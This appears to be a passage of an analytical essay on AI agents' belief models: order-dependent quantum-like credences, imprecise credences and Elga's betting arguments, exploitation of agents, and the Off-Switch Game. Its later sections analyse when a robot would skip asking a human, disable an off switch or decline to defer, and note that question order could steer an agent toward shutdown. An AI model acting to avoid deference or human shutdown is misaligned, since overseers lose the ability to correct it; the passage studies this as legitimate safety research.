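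The quantum model's compactness also makes the agent forget. In a plane, the arrow that represents the agent's beliefs can lie along only one line at a time. If pressure and temperature were incompatible questions, an agent that read a pressure gauge and then a temperature gauge would no longer be sure of the pressure, whereas an agent that conditionalizes would keep both readings.

### Predicting a person whose answers depend on order

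A machine can predict order effects in people without having order-dependent beliefs itself. Consider an assistant that wants to know whether a project is on schedule and gives this a credence of 0.50. It can ask the project's manager about the schedule and the budget, in either order. From experience, it has learned the following about him:

- If he is asked about the schedule first, he says yes with probability 0.9 when the project is on schedule and 0.3 when it is late.
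- If he is asked about the budget first, he says yes with probability 0.8, and this answer tells the assistant nothing about the schedule.
- On the second question, he repeats his first answer with probability 0.4. Otherwise he answers as if the question had come first.

If the assistant asks about the schedule first, it expects a yes with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.60. If it asks about the budget first, the probability of a yes about the schedule rises to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.68. So it predicts an order effect of 8 percentage points.

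The assistant can also allow for the effect when it interprets his answers. If he says yes about the budget and then yes about the schedule, the second yes may merely repeat the first. The probability of the second yes is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 if the project is on schedule and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it is late. Conditionalization therefore raises the assistant's credence that the project is on schedule only to 0.94/(0.94 + 0.58) = 0.62. The table gives this credence after each possible answer.

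| When it asked about the schedule | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| After a yes about the budget | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| After a no about the budget | 0.75 | 0.36 |

An answer that differs from the previous one cannot be repetition, so it counts as much as an answer to the first question. The table also shows that the assistant should ask about the schedule first if that is what it most needs to know. The assistant's credence before it asks is 0.50, whichever order it plans to use.

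The assistant could even use a quantum model of the manager. For each order of questions, the model gives ordinary probabilities for his answers, and the assistant can conditionalize on those answers as before. So if quantum models predict human judgment best, designers can use them to predict people and keep the machine's own beliefs classical. Bagarello and colleagues would then have an adviser that can model an investor's shifting expectations but still has a single estimate of the risk that both assets fall.

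### Overseeing an agent whose beliefs depend on order

Suppose the pump agent from the first section had quantum beliefs. It assigns probability 0.2 to a pump fault and 0.1 to an alarm fault, and the lines representing the two faults are at 45 degrees to each other. An operator who asks only about the pump gets 0.2. If the operator first asks for a yes or no about the alarm, the agent's probability of a pump fault becomes 0.5, whichever answer it gives. Shutting the pump down costs 30, and running a faulty pump costs 100. The agent would therefore leave the pump on in the first case, where the expected cost is 20, and shut it down in the second, where leaving it on has an expected cost of 50.

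A classical agent's credence in a pump fault might also change when it learns about the alarm. But its possible new credences, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.2, so if one result raises its credence, another must lower it. In the quantum agent, either answer raises the probability to 0.5, even though the operator has given it no evidence about the pump.

This would make the agent harder to oversee. Auditors often repeat a question later to check for errors or deception, and an honest quantum agent could fail that check. Anyone who knew the angles could also steer the agent towards a shutdown by choosing what to ask it first. Investigators would need a complete record of the questions the agent had answered, including any it had asked itself, to reconstruct why it acted.

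Software offers a partial remedy. An operator can copy an arrow stored in a computer's memory, which a physicist cannot do with an unknown quantum state. Putting each question to a fresh copy would give the same answer about the pump every time. However, the probability that both the pump and the alarm are faulty would still depend on which the agent considers first. The copies also would not show what the working agent believes after a day of answering questions.

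Overseers already have to deal with AI systems whose answers can depend on the order of questions. In a classical design, they can treat unexplained order effects as faults to measure and reduce. Faults are harder to spot in a quantum design because order effects are part of how the agent is supposed to work.

### Tests on language models

Kang tested whether a small open language model, Qwen3-4B, satisfies the QQ equality, which holds when the answers to two questions differ equally often whichever question comes first. The test used 18 pairs of questions, of which ten came from old surveys, three were adapted from those surveys by changing the people named (for example, from Clinton and Gore to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown), and five were new. Kang measured the probability the model assigned to each permitted answer directly, rather than sampling many answers. Kang then placed each possible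 first answer in the conversation and measured the probabilities for the second question.

The equality failed by more than 0.02 for 13 pairs and held for five. But the model's answers to 17 of the 18 pairs were nearly deterministic, meaning that more than half of a pair's measurements gave one answer a probability above 0.99. Seven of eight pairs were still nearly deterministic when the model was told to answer like an average American adult in the year of the survey. Unlike human polls, the model's answers showed almost no spread of opinion to analyse.

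The results also depended on arbitrary labels. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to reply "A" or "B", and Kang tried both ways of matching these letters to the answers. For Clinton and Gore, the difference in disagreement rates was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other. For four pairs, swapping the labels changed whether the equality held.

A pair counts as contextual if the two orders differ by more than the shifts in the individual ratings could explain. No pair was certified as contextual, though two were too close to the boundary to classify. Kang concludes that the test does not show whether language models are "quantum-like", and cites a study by Sagar Kumar and colleagues that did find contextuality when language models worked out what pronouns referred to.

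Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 the questions about the 2020 US election that Huang and colleagues had put to people, using 553 personas that each had the age, gender, education and region of a real participant. Unlike the human participants, GPT-5 never rated "A and B" above both of its parts or "A or B" below both, although it sometimes rated "A and B" above one part or "A or B" below one. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's often did not.

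Imannezhad and colleagues note that this pattern fits the early quantum models, which allow a conjunction to be rated above one of its parts but not above both. It also fits a classical reasoner that makes small mistakes. Suppose a language model's underlying estimates are 0.80 for Biden winning Michigan, 0.30 for Ohio and 0.29 for both. Overestimating the conjunction by 0.02 would put it above Ohio, but putting it above Michigan as well would take an error of more than 0.51. The totals of 100% would also follow if the model subtracted Biden's chance from 100 to get Trump's. GPT-5 was trained on text written after the election, so it was not in the same position as the participants.

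Researchers have also tested whether language models update as a classical agent would. A classical agent's expected future credence equals its present one, as with the assistant's 0.50. Khrennikov cites Falck, Wang and Holmes, who found that language models violate a condition of this kind. But he also cites a later explanation, that the violation comes from how these models encode each word's position. Even if the models are not classical reasoners, they may not be quantum ones either, since there are many other ways to break the classical rules.

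Researchers cannot yet determine what form a language model's beliefs take from its answers alone. The probability that a model will reply "yes" may differ from its credence in the claim. Its training text contains many human judgments, including discussions of the Linda problem, so the model may reproduce human patterns of judgment without sharing their cause. The model also calculates each answer from text that includes its earlier answers, so an ordinary program can easily produce order effects.

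According to *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, ruling out every classical model would require pairs of parallel judgments that violate a Bell inequality, a limit on how strongly separate classical systems can be correlated. Such a test assumes that neither judgment influences the other, which would be hard to guarantee inside a single language model because the same network produces both answers.

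## Two bets that an agent with imprecise credences may refuse

The main philosophical argument for imprecise credences is that some evidence is too thin to support an exact number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the example of a stranger in the street who takes a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. An onlooker wondering whether toothpaste will come next has no statistics about such people and no symmetry to rely on, so a credence of 54% seems no easier to defend than one of 18%. A range such as 10% to 80% seems to fit her evidence better. More computing power would not help, because she already has all the evidence there is.

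Treating every possibility as equally likely does not remove the difficulty. Suppose an agent knows only that a train takes between one and two hours to travel 60 kilometres. If it spreads its credence evenly over the journey times, it has credence 1/2 that the journey takes less than an hour and a half. But it could just as well spread its credence evenly over the speeds, which run from 30 to 60 kilometres an hour. A journey of less than an hour and a half requires a speed above 40, so it now gets credence 2/3. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, calls this kind of conflict arguably the thorniest problem for precise credences. An agent can avoid the conflict with a credal set that contains every distribution over the journey times, but an agent that starts from such total ignorance will find it hard to learn.

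The ends of a range can be arbitrary too. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, asks what evidence about the bag could justify an upper limit of 0.8 rather than 0.80001. A defender of ranges can reply that several ranges are reasonable, but a defender of exact credences can say the same of exact credences. Elga's thesis allows this second reply, because it requires each person to have an exact credence but does not require everyone with the same evidence to have the same one. He does not commit himself to the reply, though, and notes that it may have its own difficulties. Carr suggests that the onlooker should have an exact credence and be uncertain whether it is the right one.

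A programmer has to choose numbers whether an agent uses single probabilities or ranges. So the case for ranges depends heavily on whether the agent can act well on them, and Elga argues that it cannot.

### The bets

Suppose an agent's credence in a claim H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers it bet A, which loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 if H is false. Right after the agent decides whether to take bet A, the same person offers bet B, which wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. The agent knows in advance that it will get both offers, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H between the two decisions.

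If H has probability p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p and bet B has one of 25p − 10.

| Result of the two choices | If H is true | If H is false | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 | 12.5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet on its own has a negative lower expectation and a positive upper one. An agent that considers them separately may therefore refuse A, then refuse B, and end up with nothing. Taking both would have earned it $5 whether or not H was true.

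A classical agent never refuses both bets. It refuses A only if its credence in H is at least 0.6 and refuses B only if its credence is at most 0.4, and no single number meets both conditions. With a credence of 0.45 it takes both bets, and with a credence of 0.7 it takes only B.

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position takes at least one bet. He admits he has no further argument for this and asks readers to imagine someone who turns both down. Isaac Levi, whose rule for choosing builds on E-admissibility, had already considered a similar case and accepted that a rational agent might refuse both. He saw no obligation to use the same distribution for both decisions. Other defenders of imprecise credences have looked for a way to make the agent take at least one bet.

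### The rules Elga rejects

Elga goes through the rules that an agent with a range of credences might use to make a choice. Permissive rules, such as E-admissibility and maximality, allow the agent to refuse A because H might have probability 0.8, and to refuse B because H might have probability 0.1. If his premise is right, these rules are too lax.

A strict rule turns the range into exact prices. For example, the agent could bet as if its credence were the midpoint of the range, 0.45, and so take both bets. It would then have to set a price of exactly 45 dollars on a ticket that pays 100 dollars if H is true. Elga argues that evidence too thin to justify a credence of 0.45 is also too thin to justify a price of 45 dollars.

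Three other proposals require the agent to take B after refusing A but leave B optional when it is the only bet on offer:

- **Narrowing.** The agent drops the distributions that disagree with what it has just done. Refusing A narrows its range to 0.6 to 0.8, so it takes B. Elga objects that this changes the agent's beliefs without any new evidence. Someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho and confident of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket.
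- **Planning.** When the agent refuses A, it plans to take B and then carries out the plan.
- **Judging sequences.** Each refusal is rational by itself, but the sequence of two refusals is not.

Elga makes the same objection to both the proposal about planning and the proposal about judging sequences. Sally, who cares only about money, has refused A and is now offered B. Elga compares this with a situation in which she is only ever offered B. Her beliefs about H and the monetary results of taking or refusing B are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality must require the same of her in both. But the two proposals forbid her to refuse B after she has refused A, and allow her to refuse it when it is the only offer. Elga adds that if Sally does not mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them has no more force for her than a rule against breaking mirrors.

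### Elga's corrections

Elga originally counted maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdraws this, crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A maximin agent that looks ahead takes both bets, because it can work out its second choice before making its first:

- If it has taken A, adding B raises its lower expectation from −5 to 5, so it will take B.
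- If it has refused A, taking B would reduce its lower expectation from 0 to −7.5, so it will refuse B.
- Taking A therefore leads to 5 dollars and refusing A leads to nothing, so it takes A.

Reasoning from the last choice to the first is called backward induction. Chandler proves that a maximin agent that reasons this way never refuses both bets, whatever its range of probabilities for H. If the lowest probability of H is above 0.4, bet B has a positive lower expectation, so an agent that refused A would take B. If the lowest probability is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a lower expectation of at most 0. Taking A has a lower expectation of at least 5, because the agent can add B and will leave it out only if A alone has a higher lower expectation. The agent therefore takes A. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own credences, remembers its first choice, and expects to follow maximin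 at the second.

The agent must also count the bets it already holds. If it judged B without considering A, it would refuse B even after taking A. Foreseeing this, it would refuse A as well.

Elga also concedes that the midpoint rule is worse than he had thought. He had assumed that an agent following it would bet like a classical one, but Sarah Moss found a case in which it does not. A three-horse race shows how this can happen. If the agent knows nothing about which horse will win, its range for each horse is 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. It will therefore pay 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1 if a given horse wins, and so spend 1.50 on three tickets that together return 1.

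The errata undermine Elga's conclusion that no acceptable rule exists, since maximin passes his test. But maximin can be far too cautious, and Elga notes that it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

### Can a permissive agent look ahead?

An agent that uses E-admissibility or maximality may refuse both bets even if it looks ahead, as Chandler also shows. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take or refuse B, whatever it does about A. If H has probability 0.8, taking A is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−5) = 0, while refusing it is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The agent may therefore refuse A. When offered B, it may refuse that too, because B has an expected value of −7.5 if H has probability 0.1.

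In July 2026, users of the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, debated this in the comments on a post about Elga's paper, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Michael St Jules argued that even a permissive agent should take A. Taking A could leave the agent with both bets, and refusing it could leave the agent with neither. Having both is better than having neither, whether or not H is true. For every other pairing of a result of taking A with a result of refusing it, which one is better depends on whether H is true. If the agent ignores the comparisons it cannot settle, it has a reason to take A and no reason to refuse.

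The post's author replied with objections written by the AI model Claude. One was that the agent is choosing between both bets and neither only if it would take B after taking A but refuse B after refusing A. If it would take B either way, it is choosing between both bets and B alone. If it would refuse B either way, it is choosing between A alone and neither. It cannot rank the options in either pair. A maximin agent has a reason to let its choice about B depend on A, because B protects it if it already holds A but is a gamble if it does not. A permissive agent has no such reason, because under any given distribution B adds the same amount to its expected winnings whether or not it holds A.

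A bigger problem with St Jules's argument is the step of ignoring comparisons that the agent cannot settle. In the example above, refusing A was better by 5 dollars if H had probability 0.8, so ignoring that comparison means disregarding a distribution in the agent's credal set. A designer could add a rule to ignore such comparisons, but the rule does not follow from backward induction.

Another commenter proposed treating the two decisions as one choice among four options: A only, B only, both or neither. The agent can then rule out "neither" because "both" is always better. But an agent that chooses "B only" must still take B after refusing A, when its permissive rule would allow it to refuse B too. The proposal therefore works only if the agent sticks to its choice. The commenter accepted that the proposal is close to Elga's proposal about sequences.

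### Sticking to a plan

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can choose reasonably without them. The assumption that Sally's earlier refusal cannot matter is open to doubt. St Jules points to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach town, so a traveller who cannot stick to a plan to pay is left behind.

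The comparison is imperfect because the traveller's plan changes what the driver does, while Sally's plan affects only her own later choice. Still, she can foresee that without a plan she may miss out on 5 dollars. A person might need a reason to keep a plan that she no longer cares about, but a program can store its plan and carry it out. The drawback, as with Ellsberg's urn, is that the agent's choices then depend on its history.

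In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts answers Elga without using plans. On this view, the agent has a single credence in H, but it is vague which number in the range it is, just as it is vague how few hairs make a man bald. The agent should maximize expected utility as usual. It should take only A if its credence is below 0.4, both bets if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and only B if it is above 0.6. No credence in the range justifies refusing both, so an agent that does so has definitely made a mistake, even though there is no fact about which refusal was the mistake. Rationality also requires the same thing of Sally in both of her situations, although it is vague what it requires.

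This is a good account of why refusing both bets is irrational, but a designer cannot build an agent from it. When B is offered, a program has to either take it or refuse it. If the program decides by picking one number from the range and using it from then on, it becomes a classical agent. A designer could instead use maximin with backward induction, or a permissive rule with a stored plan.

### Offers that come without warning

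Both designs require the agent to know in advance which bets it will be offered, and AI agents often don't know this. A maximin agent that is offered A without knowing about B refuses A, because A's lower expectation is −5. When it is later offered B, it refuses B as well.

The commenter with the four options wasn't troubled by this, reasoning that agents with less information make worse decisions. But Claude pointed out in the same discussion that a classical agent takes at least one of the bets even if it doesn't know that B is coming. It refuses A only if its credence in H is at least 0.6, which makes B clearly attractive when it arrives. An agent with a range of credences has to coordinate its separate choices, while a classical agent's choices fit together automatically as long as its credence stays the same. This is a practical advantage for any agent that faces a long stream of unpredictable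 offers.

### Missing a gain and taking a loss

Refusing both bets is less harmful than accepting a Dutch book, because the agent keeps what it had. Nobody profits from its refusals either, because anyone who offered both bets would have lost 5 dollars if the agent had taken them.

But permissive rules can also let an agent lose money for certain. With the same range of 0.1 to 0.8, a ticket that pays 10 dollars if H is true has an expected value between 1 and 8 dollars. The agent may buy the ticket for 4 dollars because some distributions make it worth more, then sell it for 3 dollars because others make it worth less. It has then lost a dollar whether or not H is true, and it may repeat both trades.

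The designer can prevent this by having the agent trade only when the trade has a positive expected value under every distribution in its credal set. A series of such trades also has a positive expected value under every distribution, so it can't add up to a certain loss unless the credal set changes along the way. However, the agent will miss some certain gains. It will refuse both of Elga's bets if it considers them one at a time, even though taking both guarantees a gain.

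### Will exploitation make AI agents classical?

Some writers on AI safety expect advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility because other agents would otherwise exploit them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a version of this argument inspired by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It relies on a theorem that an agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility whenever its preferences satisfy four axioms:

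- **Completeness.** The agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.

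According to the argument, an agent that breaks any of these axioms will accept a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off. Developers and competition will remove such weaknesses, so capable AI systems will behave like expected utility maximizers.

If this were right, it would count against many agents with credal sets, because permissive rules violate completeness. An agent using maximality has no preference between bet A and no bet, but it isn't indifferent either. If it were indifferent, adding a cent to bet A would make it prefer A, but the extra cent doesn't have that effect.

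Bales rejects each step of the argument. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of some disaster, which may be unwise but does not guarantee a loss.

Elliott Thornley has argued that exploitation gives AI systems no reason to satisfy completeness, while Bales suspects that it does give them one. The ticket bought for 4 dollars and sold for 3 suggests that the answer depends on how the agent decides whether to trade. Such trades can exploit an agent that chooses freely among permitted options, but not one that trades only when every distribution in its credal set favours the trade.

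Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid all exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, yet they vote by majority, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. To exploit such preferences in an AI system, someone would have to know them and be able to offer the right trades. It may be easier to exploit the system by lying to it or by knowing more about the stock market than it does. Making every preference fit the axioms also takes computing power and effort that developers could use to make the system better informed.

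Finally, the conclusion would predict very little by itself, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. This could still maximize utility, because the agent may value an apple more at the end than it did at the start. To predict what a system will do, one has to know what it is likely to value.

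Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards maximizing expected utility, mainly in situations they often face. Exploitation should soon eliminate an agent that buys at 4 and sells at 3. It would put less pressure on an agent that refuses both of Elga's bets, because no exploiter gains from the refusals. That agent could still lose out to competitors in some settings. A trading program that misses guaranteed profits will earn less than its rivals, while a program that manages a pump may never face such a pair of bets.

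### When no option is better than any other

A wide credal set can also cause trouble in a single decision. Anthony DiGiovanni's post *Should you go with your best guess?* has provoked a long dispute about this on LessWrong, a forum where many AI alignment researchers write. DiGiovanni argues that we should sometimes suspend judgment about which of two outcomes is more likely. For example, someone may think hard about whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe for humanity less likely, and find that neither side has the better case but that the two don't seem equally good either. If forced to guess, they would say that a pause reduces the risk, but the guess would feel arbitrary.

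Suppose this person's credence that a pause helps runs from 0.45 to 0.65, and a pause is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms. The expected value of pausing runs from −0.1 to 0.3. Under maximality, both pausing and not pausing are permissible.

One commenter objected that when someone has to choose between only two options, their best guess is what matters. He added that the benefits of a more complicated model of belief have to outweigh its drawbacks. DiGiovanni replied that acting on a guess when forced to does not turn the guess into a belief. DiGiovanni also considers it circular to claim that exact credences lead to better decisions if "better" means a higher expected utility according to those same credences.

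The charge of circularity is fair, but it applies only to that way of measuring success. A designer can run a classical agent and an imprecise one in the same thousand test environments and compare the rewards they actually earn. Nobody can do this for a decision like whether to pause AI development, which is made at most a few times and whose results take decades to appear.

Decisions with very long-term effects are also where imprecise credences do the most damage. Suppose a charity can hand out a medicine that will certainly save 10 lives. The medicine also affects births, economic growth and much else, and the expected value of these effects ranges from −1,000 to 1,000 lives across the charity's credal set. The total ranges from −990 to 1,010, so maximality does not favour handing out the medicine over doing nothing. DiGiovanni accepts more generally that people who care equally about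 everyone, including those in the distant future, have no non-arbitrary reason to prefer any action to any other. Many consequences have not even occurred to them, which makes a narrow range of expected values even harder to justify.

Critics reply that such people should act as if they had exact credences. The July 2026 post's author holds that credences should be exact, and so does not worry about DiGiovanni's conclusion. But an exact credence can hide the problem without solving it. Suppose one project will do either a million units of good or a million units of harm, while another will certainly do 10 units of good. If a classical agent has credence 0.51 that the first project will do good, its expected value is 20,000 and the agent chooses it. With credence 0.49, the expected value is −20,000 and the agent chooses the other project. The evidence is probably too weak to tell 0.51 from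 0.49. The post's author agrees that choosing between such uncertain projects would be close to arbitrary, and recommends research to reduce the uncertainty. An agent with imprecise credences might well do that research too, so the two views differ most when there is no time for research or when it would not help.

Paralysis is much less of a threat to an agent with a limited task. DiGiovanni thinks that exact credences are almost never justified, but that most short-term decisions would be the same for every credence in the range. The pump agent can compare the cost of a shutdown with the cost of a breakdown, and its designers can tell it to ignore the distant future. An agent that tried to benefit everyone who will ever live would find that nearly all its options were permissible. It would still act, but its choice among them would depend on something else, such as the order in which the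 program listed them.

Maximin would break the tie in the medicine example in favour of doing nothing, but only because the charity assigned doing nothing a value of exactly 0 and attached all the uncertainty to the medicine. The charity could instead have valued the medicine at exactly 10 lives and given doing nothing a range from −1,000 to 1,000. The difference between the two options would still range from −990 to 1,010, but maximin would now choose the medicine. A designer who relies on maximin to make an agent cautious therefore has to decide which option counts as safe.

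## Deferring to a human who can switch the agent off

An agent that cannot tell which of its options is safe could ask a person. But an agent that maximizes expected utility may have a reason to escape human control, because it usually can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the designer give the agent the goal of serving a human's preferences but leave it uncertain what they are. The human's decision to use the off switch is then valuable evidence about those preferences, so the agent has a reason to leave the switch working.

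The argument for deferring assumes that the agent uses classical probability. An agent with a credal set sometimes prefers to avoid evidence, even when the evidence is free, so it might also prefer not to ask the human.

### The Off-Switch Game

In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. U may be negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot has three options:

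- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, later gave an example that *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses to examine the argument. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Deferring therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings that Alice prevents, which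 have a probability of 0.4 and an average utility of −20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds even when the robot is confident. For example, if U is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but booking it is worth 40 on average and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

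The result holds only because Alice's choice depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If a faulty switch turned Rob off 40% of the time whatever the hotel was worth, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to book at once.

People also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They analyse this trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

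σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s is the average rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with U, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. So a robot has more reason to defer when it is very uncertain and the human's choices track U closely. It has less reason when it strongly favours one option and expects the human to overrule it often.

In simulations of the game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The game assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

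### Why free information helps a classical agent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that a classical agent never lowers its expected utility by getting free information before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

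The pump agent from the first section illustrates the theorem. Without the alarm, it leaves the pump on, at an expected cost of 20. With the alarm, it can choose separately for each signal. If the alarm rings (probability 0.3), it shuts the pump down at a cost of 30. If the alarm stays silent, it leaves the pump on at an expected cost of 2.9. Its overall expected cost is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2.9 ≈ 11. The alarm could not have raised the expected cost, because the agent could have left the pump on whatever the signal.

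The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns and then choose accordingly. It also assumes that learning doesn't change the agent's options or what they are worth. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express*. Telling them who did it costs no money, but it makes the book less enjoyable to read.

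The agent must also be able to tell what evidence it has. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes a clock whose single hand points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. From a distance, a glance rules out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 2, the agent learns that it is at 1, 2 or 3, so its credence that the number is odd rises to 2/3. It then accepts a bet that wins 40 cents if the number is odd and loses 60 cents if it is even. If the hand is at an odd number, the agent accepts a matching bet on even numbers instead, so an agent that looks is certain to lose 60 cents. It could avoid the loss if it knew which position its glance had ruled out, because it could then infer that the hand was at the opposite one.

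A real computer may not satisfy the assumption about conditionalization either. Neth points out that exact conditionalization is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. An agent that gives any positive probability to updating incorrectly will, in some situations, maximize expected utility by refusing free information. So Good's theorem does not guarantee that every agent with precise credences will accept it.

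### When learning makes a range wider

Credal sets cause a different failure, through dilation. In the first section's example, an agent that knew nothing about a claim learned that a fair coin had landed heads if and only if the claim was true. Its credence in heads then spread from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Now suppose the agent must decide whether to pay 4 for a ticket that returns 10 if the coin landed heads. It can first find out for free whether the coin matches the claim, where heads matches a true claim and tails matches a false one.

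If the agent doesn't find out whether the two match, the ticket has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 under every distribution in its credal set, so it buys the ticket. If it learns that they match, a distribution that gave the claim probability y now gives heads probability y. If it learns that they don't match, that distribution gives heads probability 1 − y. Either way, the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1 across the credal set, and the ticket's lower expectation falls to −4.

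A maximin agent therefore refuses the ticket after either answer and ends up with 0. If it anticipates this, it will pay up to 1 to avoid hearing the answer. A classical agent would never pay to avoid a free answer. If its credence in the claim is 0.9, it buys the ticket only after a match, when the ticket is worth 5, so the answer raises its expected value from 1 to 2.5. If its credence is 0.5, it buys the ticket whatever the answer.

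The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credences. He argues that if an agent knows its credence in heads will range from 0 to 1 whatever it learns, it should have that range already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the range leaves out part of what the agent believes. Each distribution's present credence in heads is the average of its credence after a match, y, and its credence after a mismatch, 1 − y. That average is 0.5, as classical probability requires. A match and a mismatch also lead to different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same in both, because a distribution that makes heads very likely after a match makes it very unlikely after a mismatch.

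This is a good defence of the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't help a maximin agent make better use of the answer. A maximin agent judges each decision only by its worst distribution, so it can't use the difference between the two sets.

### Would such an agent refuse to ask?

Designers may want agents with imprecise credences because evidence is often thin, but such agents sometimes avoid information. Neth applies this problem to the Off-Switch Game. Asking a human is a way to get information, so these agents may not ask.

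The conclusion does not follow if Alice never makes a mistake. Deferring then gives her U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Whatever U is, she gets at least as much as she would if Rob booked at once or did nothing. Deferring therefore has at least as high an expected value as either alternative under every distribution in Rob's credal set, so its lower expectation is also at least as high. A maximin agent has no reason to avoid deferring, however wide its credal set is.

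It also makes no difference in this game whether Alice's answer takes effect automatically or Rob chooses again after hearing it. A yes shows that the booking is worth at least 0 to her and a no shows that it is worth less, so either answer settles Rob's choice and dilation cannot affect it. The argument works only if Alice is fallible or Rob has a later choice that her answer does not settle.

Rob has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to Alice. If asked, she answers by pressing a yes or no button, but the buttons may be swapped, and Rob's credence that they are correct ranges from 0 to 1. This has the same structure as the coin and the ticket. If Rob hears Alice's answer and then chooses, maximin leads it to drop the plan whichever answer it hears, which is worth 0. If her answer takes effect automatically, the lower expectation is −2, because the buttons might be swapped.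 Rob therefore goes ahead without asking, which is worth 1.

But this result requires extreme ignorance. If every distribution in the credal set gives the buttons more than a 60% chance of being correct, asking has the higher lower expectation, so a maximin agent asks. A classical agent has the same threshold for letting Alice's answer take effect automatically, but applies it to a single credence.

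Neth's other argument, about misleading answers, applies to classical agents too. Suppose the hotel is again equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, and Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she wants the hotel. Booking at once is still worth 40, while deferring is worth (1 − e) × 40.5 − e × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41e. A classical Rob therefore stops deferring when e is above about 1.2%. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but only because it could ignore a no and book anyway. The chance that the no was a mistake would be only about 16%, but if it was, booking would gain Alice 45 on average, compared with an average loss of 5 if she meant it.

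Imprecision about the error rate makes Rob less willing to defer. Suppose Rob knows only that e is between 0 and 0.02. A classical agent that spreads its credence evenly over this range expects an error rate of 0.01, so deferring is worth 40.09 and it asks. A maximin agent assumes the worst case, an error rate of 0.02, so deferring is worth 39.68 and it books without asking.

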